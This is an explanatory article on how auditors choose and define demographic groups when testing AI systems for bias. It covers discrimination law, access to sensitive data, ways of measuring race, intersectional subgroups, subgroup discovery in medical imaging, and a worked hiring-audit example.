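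Section 14 of the United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010 would let people claim direct discrimination based on a combination of two characteristics, but successive governments have not brought it into force. In April 2025 the Labour government asked for evidence on whether to do so. Even if in force, the section would not cover combinations of three characteristics or indirect discrimination, the closest British equivalent of disparate impact. A biased hiring tool that never uses race or sex as an input would more likely involve indirect discrimination.

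### Access to sensitive data

An auditor can compare groups only with data about who belongs to them. EU data protection law treats racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation as special categories of data and generally prohibits their use, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Sex and age are not special categories. An auditor in Europe can therefore compare women with men much more easily than they can compare ethnic groups, and can rarely study groups defined by a combination of attributes, such as disabled women.

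The EU's AI Act adds an exception for finding and correcting bias. In its original form, the exception covered only the providers of high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants. The 2026 amendment extended it to other AI systems and to the organizations that use them, while keeping the condition that the processing be strictly necessary. The main safeguards are these:

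- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
- The organization limits access to the data, protects it with measures such as pseudonyms, and does not pass it on.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or reached the end of the storage period.
- It records why it needed the data.

The exception permits processing, but it doesn't oblige anyone to disclose their ethnicity, and it doesn't specify which categories to use. Deleting the data makes it harder for someone else to repeat the audit under a different coding. An organization can reduce this problem by calculating the rates for both detailed and combined groups before it deletes the records, and keeping the totals.

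*Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024) lists several options for an auditor without individual records, including inferring group membership, linking existing datasets, and testing a résumé scanner with fictional names common in different communities. Such a test needs no sensitive data about real applicants, and the tester chooses the groups. A name can suggest that an applicant is a woman of Korean descent, but it can't easily suggest a disability. The test also measures how a name affects the tool's output rather than how actual applicants fare.

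Bogen also lists aggregation, or combining individual records, as a way to protect privacy. But where the risk comes from publishing figures for very small groups, an organization can keep those groups separate during the audit. It can let an auditor examine the detailed data under strict access controls, then publish only the broader results.

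## How can an auditor choose the groups?

An auditor can take the groups from discrimination law, choose them by how a system might cause harm, divide people as finely as the sample allows, or search the data for groups with high error rates. No single method is enough. The law and the likely causes of harm give the best reasons to include a group, but a search can find failures that nobody expected. Sample size limits what the auditor can conclude about each group.

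### Legal categories

Legal categories make audits easier to compare and give a company less freedom to pick groups that make its system look good. Companies also often have the data already. But some official lists are short. Bogen reports that Colorado's insurance regulator requires insurers to include only four racial and ethnic groups (Hispanic people, black people, white people, and Asians and Pacific Islanders together), which leaves out Native Americans.

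The law also covers only some of the traits that affect how well a system works for someone. A voice assistant may fail on certain accents, and a face detector on certain hairstyles. Bogen suggests considering these traits and others, such as language and socioeconomic status, and consulting the people affected before collecting any data. They may know of failures the developers haven't thought of. Official definitions can be too narrow as well. Some people who consider themselves disabled don't meet the legal definition, and an audit that relied on it would count them as non-disabled.

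### Groups based on the cause of harm

"Race" in a data file can mean how people identify, which box they ticked on a form, or what race someone else took them to be. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that race is several related variables, not one fixed attribute, and that researchers should use the one that fits the harm they are studying. They adapt a table by the sociologist Roth, which includes these measures:

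| Measure of race | Who decides | Suited to studying |
|---|---|---|
| Box ticked on a form | The person | Disease rates, population change |
| Race judged at first sight | An observer | Racial profiling, discrimination in public |
| Race judged from accent, language or surname | An observer, after some contact | Discrimination at work and in housing |
| Skin colour and other physical features | Usually an observer | Discrimination, criminal justice, health care |

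Measuring a sensitive attribute the wrong way can make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a bank's clerks rate applicants in person, and the bank approves 40% of those who look black to the clerks and 60% of everyone else. If a quarter of the applicants who call themselves black don't look black to the clerks, the approval rate for self-identified black applicants is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 60% = 45%. An auditor who grouped applicants by the race they gave on the application form would measure a gap of 15 points instead of 20.

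This advice partly conflicts with Bogen's guide, which reports that experts strongly recommend self-identified data because observers often misclassify people. But an observer's impression, even a mistaken one, matters when it causes the harm. If an auditor needs both kinds of information, it is safest to record them in separate columns and never treat the observer's guess as the person's identity.

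Hanna and colleagues also object to treating racial categories as neutral facts. Until 1960, interviewers for the US census decided people's race, and since then people have classified themselves. A federal directive of 1977 set five standard groups, which schools and companies then adopted. The COMPAS file uses a similar list, but the journalists who obtained it did not know how the county had assigned defendants to the categories. Researchers have also found that the same person's race can differ between records. They have found that an arrest can change how people identify themselves, so in criminal justice data the outcome can affect a person's group as well as the other way round.

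Racial comparisons can still be useful. Hanna and colleagues want to keep them because racism affects people's lives, even though racial categories are social inventions. An auditor should therefore say who assigned people to the groups, when, and from what list of categories.

### Where should the splitting stop?

Choosing the finest groups that the sample supports gives an auditor no natural place to stop, though it seems more objective than relying on a theory of harm. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* considers a survey with 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation. Combining them gives 2,520 groups, even without sex, age or disability. The paper argues that nobody has given a good moral reason for stopping at any particular level. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* points out that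 combined groups also tend to be small, which makes it hard to check whether a model is fair to them. A dataset of 100,000 people divided into 2,520 groups would have an average of about 40 people in each.

Kong (2022), in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, describes a dilemma in choosing groups. If fairness requires equal rates for every combination of attributes, the auditor must keep splitting groups until each contains one person. If the auditor stops earlier, the choice of groups is arbitrary, and the audit may miss bias against a combination it left out.

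Two papers offer statistical responses to the first half of the dilemma, the noisy rates of small groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* proposes hypothesis tests and a minimum standard that the model must meet for every group, so a small group's noisy rate does not have to equal everyone else's. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes a measure that accounts for uncertainty and group size.

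These methods help an auditor decide what to conclude about a group, but not whether the group belongs in the audit. If sample size alone decided that, the majority would be divided most finely. With a minimum of 200 people per group, an auditor could split 8,000 white applicants into 40 groups while 150 Native American applicants stayed in "other". It is better to choose groups for a reason connected to the system, and to report "too few people to tell" where that is the result. This partly answers the second half of Kong's dilemma. A choice based on a stated cause of harm can still be wrong, but it isn't arbitrary, because others can dispute the reason.

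Kong also objects more broadly that most fairness research reduces intersectionality to combinations of attributes and overlooks how racism, sexism and other forms of oppression work together. Kong's example is the face analysis programs in *Gender Shades*, which made the most errors for darker women. A table of error rates does not show why the training photographs included so few black women or why technology companies employed so few, and equalizing the rates would not fix either problem.

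Kong is right that equal rates alone do not make a system fair. But Kong does not propose abandoning categories, and an auditor would still need rates for combined groups to notice the problem. Kong's objection is a better argument for investigating the causes of a gap than for measuring it differently.

### Searching for groups with high error rates

An auditor can search for groups without naming them in advance. Kearns and colleagues' method searches combinations of recorded sensitive attributes. *Subgroup discovery* instead forms groups from the data the model processes, such as images. This is useful in medicine, where developers often lack information about patients or don't publish it. In a review of AI medical devices approved in the United States, fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity.

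Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, tried subgroup discovery on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. They simplified an existing method called DOMINO, which works in four steps:

1. A separate image model, CLIP, turns each picture into a list of numbers that describe its appearance. A standard technique then shortens the list.
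2. The auditor adds the tested model's own prediction for that picture.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts the pictures into groups with similar descriptions and predictions, here 15 groups. A setting called γ controls how much weight the predictions get.
4. The auditor assigns new pictures to the same groups and measures the model's accuracy in each.

The first three steps use neither the correct diagnoses nor any information about the patients. Measuring accuracy on new pictures is important because searching a single dataset will always find some groups that did badly by chance.

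To check the search, the researchers added a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to X-rays, then trained a model on data in which these artificial marks were more common among sick patients. An auditor who knew about only one mark would have missed much of the resulting gap. The search was given no information about either mark, but it found groups whose accuracies matched those of the real combinations of marks.

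A follow-up study used the same collection of X-rays and added more measures of performance, along with statistical tests. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to detect an enlarged heart and tested it on 22,281 X-rays. Its accuracy varied more between the discovered groups than between groups based on recorded information:

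| Groups compared | Lowest and highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.87 and 0.88 |
| Under 60 and over 60 | 0.84 and 0.91 |
| White, black and Asian patients | 0.83 and 0.87 |
| All recorded groups, including other illnesses and type of image | 0.80 and 0.94 |
| 15 discovered groups | 0.61 and 0.92 |

After correction for the number of tests, accuracy in 11 of the 15 discovered groups differed significantly from accuracy on all other images, compared with 8 of 17 recorded groups.

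The figure of 0.61 partly results from how the method forms groups. The model predicted an enlarged heart for almost everyone in that group, so it found 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2% of the normal ones. Because the clustering uses the model's predictions, it can put the positive ones in a single group, which will then have high true and false positive rates whatever the images show. The group's accuracy can be low even if the model's risk estimates are perfect. If 100 patients each have a 61% risk and the model flags them all, it will be wrong for about 39 of them.

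Bissoto and colleagues argue that different rates of disease cannot explain the gaps, because the true positive rate and AUC also varied between groups. But sorting people by the model's own scores can also change both measures. The discovered groups are more convincing when their members share a recognizable feature. One group, with an accuracy of 0.76, contained many patients with pacemakers, and manual inspection suggested that the model had been relying on the device. When the researchers retrained the model to do better on this group, balanced accuracy on patients with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had labels for pacemakers, so chance may explain some of the gain.

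### Image features and social groups

Most of the discovered groups didn't correspond to social groups. In the 2026 study, they were most strongly associated with the angle of the X-ray and with medical devices visible in it. Sex was mildly associated with five groups, and "Pacific Islander" was the only ethnicity significantly associated with any of them. In the 2025 study, groups of skin lesions matched the lesions' size and colour but not the patients' sex. One group contained 721 harmless lesions and 17 malignant ones, and the model classified only 5% of them correctly.

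A search of this kind can't replace a comparison of racial groups, but it may help explain the results. Suppose a model is 76% accurate for patients with pacemakers and 88% accurate for everyone else. If 30% of older patients and 5% of younger ones have a pacemaker, the model will be 84.4% accurate for older patients and 87.4% accurate for younger ones. A comparison by age would show a gap of only 3 points, instead of the 12-point gap between patients with and without pacemakers, and the auditor might dismiss it. After finding a group with high error rates, the auditor should check which patients are overrepresented in it.

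The choice of image model is also a kind of coding decision. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with a version trained on medical data, the range of accuracies was similar but the groups were different. Several now involved lung disease, and one consisted of older patients. Some groups had no explanation under either version. A hospital can still send the images in those groups to a specialist for review, but it can't tell any community of patients that the model works badly for them.

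Benthall and Haynes proposed using machine learning to replace race with "race-like" categories based on patterns such as residential segregation. Hanna and colleagues object that housing patterns may be a poor guide to how race works in a court or a hospital, and that people would interpret the new categories as race anyway. The same caution applies to subgroup discovery, because finding where a model fails doesn't establish which kinds of people exist.

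### Does a gap show that the model is unfair?

In the earlier example of two patient groups, a risk score that was exactly right for everybody still missed 30% of hospital admissions in group A and 56% in group B. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows how general this problem is. It analyses several ways in which groups can differ, such as in their characteristics, their rates of disease, or their risks despite the same characteristics. Even the best possible model does not guarantee equal performance in any of these cases, and more data would not remove the gap.

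They suggest comparing each group with the whole population after reweighting the population to resemble the group. In group B, a quarter of patients had a score of 70% and the rest had 30%. If the auditor gives the whole population this mix, its false negative rate becomes

(0.75 × 0.30) / (0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.30) = 56%

The reweighted population has the same false negative rate as group B, so the mix of risks explains the entire gap. If patients in group B with a score of 30% actually had a 40% risk, the group's false negative rate would be 63.2% and the reweighted population's would be 60.7%. The remaining 2.5-point gap would show that the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups. This gap understates the problem because the population includes group B.

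Pfohl and colleagues applied the method to racial and ethnic groups in two tasks based on US census data. Differences in people's recorded characteristics explained more of the gaps between groups in predicting income than in predicting public health insurance. For insurance, adding a person's group to the model's inputs improved predictions for nearly every group, so people with the same recorded characteristics seem to have different chances of coverage depending on their group.

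The adjustment can also hide a model's flaws. If a model ignores facts that would help it predict outcomes for one group, matching people on the facts it does use may remove the gap, even though a better model could have served that group well. The method also can't detect that some people are missing from the data or that the labels are biased. Pfohl and colleagues assume that fairness means accurate prediction, which isn't true of every decision. If low wages are themselves the result of discrimination, matching loan applicants on income will hide the effect of that discrimination. An auditor should therefore publish the unadjusted gap first, then the adjusted one with a list of what they adjusted for.

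### Attributes with many values

Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, argue that reducing an attribute with many values to two groups loses information about discrimination, and they call for measures that accept many values and several attributes directly. Of the 20 existing measures in their table, nine are defined for an attribute with two values, and only three accept several attributes at once. But they mark all nine as extendable to more values, so an auditor doesn't have to merge groups for lack of a suitable measure.

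Age and income are harder, because the auditor must decide where each band begins. *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (Asudeh, Asoodeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for features such as income that chooses the boundaries so that every band has the same mix of demographic groups. In the paper's example, 16 people from two equally large groups are sorted by income. With four bands of four people, the lowest band would contain three members of one group and one of the other. Bands of six, two, four and four people would each contain equal numbers from both groups.

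Asudeh and colleagues' method is for preparing data before sharing it, not for dividing the sensitive attribute in an audit, and they say it doesn't guarantee fair decisions later. Balancing the bands makes them fit the original incomes less well. Sometimes no perfectly balanced set exists, so they provide a version that tolerates small imbalances. For age, an auditor can choose boundaries that relate to the decision, such as the usual retirement age for a loan, and then repeat the calculation with each boundary moved by two or three years to see whether the gap disappears, which would show that it depended on the boundary.

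### A worked example

Suppose a company uses a program to score recorded job interviews, and an auditor has the results for 4,000 candidates. Before looking at who passed, the auditor writes down which groups to compare and why. The auditor chooses race because the law protects it, and first language because speech recognition may work badly for some accents. A full audit would also include sex, age and disability.

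At this stage the auditor may look at the number of people in each group but not at their results. This prevents fairness hacking, because nobody can choose a coding for the score it gives. The auditor decides to combine race with first language for Asian candidates, the only minority group in this file with enough people in both language groups. The plan also requires a group to have at least 200 people before the auditor gives a verdict on it.

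| Coding | Group | Candidates | Passed | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racial groups | White | 2,400 | 1,200 | 50% | 48–52% |
| | Non-white | 1,420 | 636 | 45% | 42–47% |
| Separate racial groups | Black | 600 | 276 | 46% | 42–50% |
| | Asian | 800 | 352 | 44% | 41–47% |
| | Native American | 20 | 8 | 40% | 22–61% |
| | Not recorded | 180 | 88 | 49% | 42–56% |
| First language | English | 3,200 | 1,636 | 51% | 49–53% |
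| | Other | 800 | 288 | 36% | 33–39% |
| Race and language | Asian, English | 400 | 208 | 52% | 47–57% |
| | Asian, other | 400 | 144 | 36% | 31–41% |

The overall pass rate is 48.1%. The fairness violation is 0.07 when candidates are divided into two racial groups and 0.25 when they are divided by first language. Asian candidates whose first language is English pass at about the same rate as other English speakers, so the lower Asian average comes from the half of the group with a different first language. An auditor who used only the usual racial categories would have found a modest gap and missed that first language was its probable cause.

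The auditor's report must account for every candidate. "Non-white" merges black, Asian and Native American candidates and leaves out the 180 with no recorded race. The 20 Native American candidates have their own row, but their interval is too wide to support a conclusion. Including these 20 people in the violation for separate racial groups would raise it from 0.09 to 0.17. If only 11 candidates had reported a speech impairment, the report should say that the audit could not test the program for them, even though the program might well fail them.

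The auditor also has to justify the reference group. For first language, English speakers are a reasonable choice if the developers built the speech recognition mainly for them, and the ratio is then 36.0 / 51.1 = 0.70. If the reference group is all candidates, the ratio is 0.75, because the disadvantaged group lowers the reference average. The plan should name one of these ratios as the main result, and readers can calculate the other from the counts. Each interval in the table covers only one group, so the auditor should add wider intervals that hold for all the groups together.

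The auditor could test whether the program is at fault by asking experienced interviewers to rate a sample of the recordings and then comparing candidates with equal ratings. If those with another first language still pass less often, the program is treating equally rated people differently. If they don't, the ratings explain the gap, but the interviewers may share the program's bias against accents. Ratings of written transcripts, which hide accents, would provide a second check.

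The auditor should search for unexpected groups only after this, using half the recordings. Suppose the search finds that the program often fails candidates whose recordings have background noise. The auditor then tests this finding on the other half, checks who those candidates are, and lists the result separately from the groups in the original plan.
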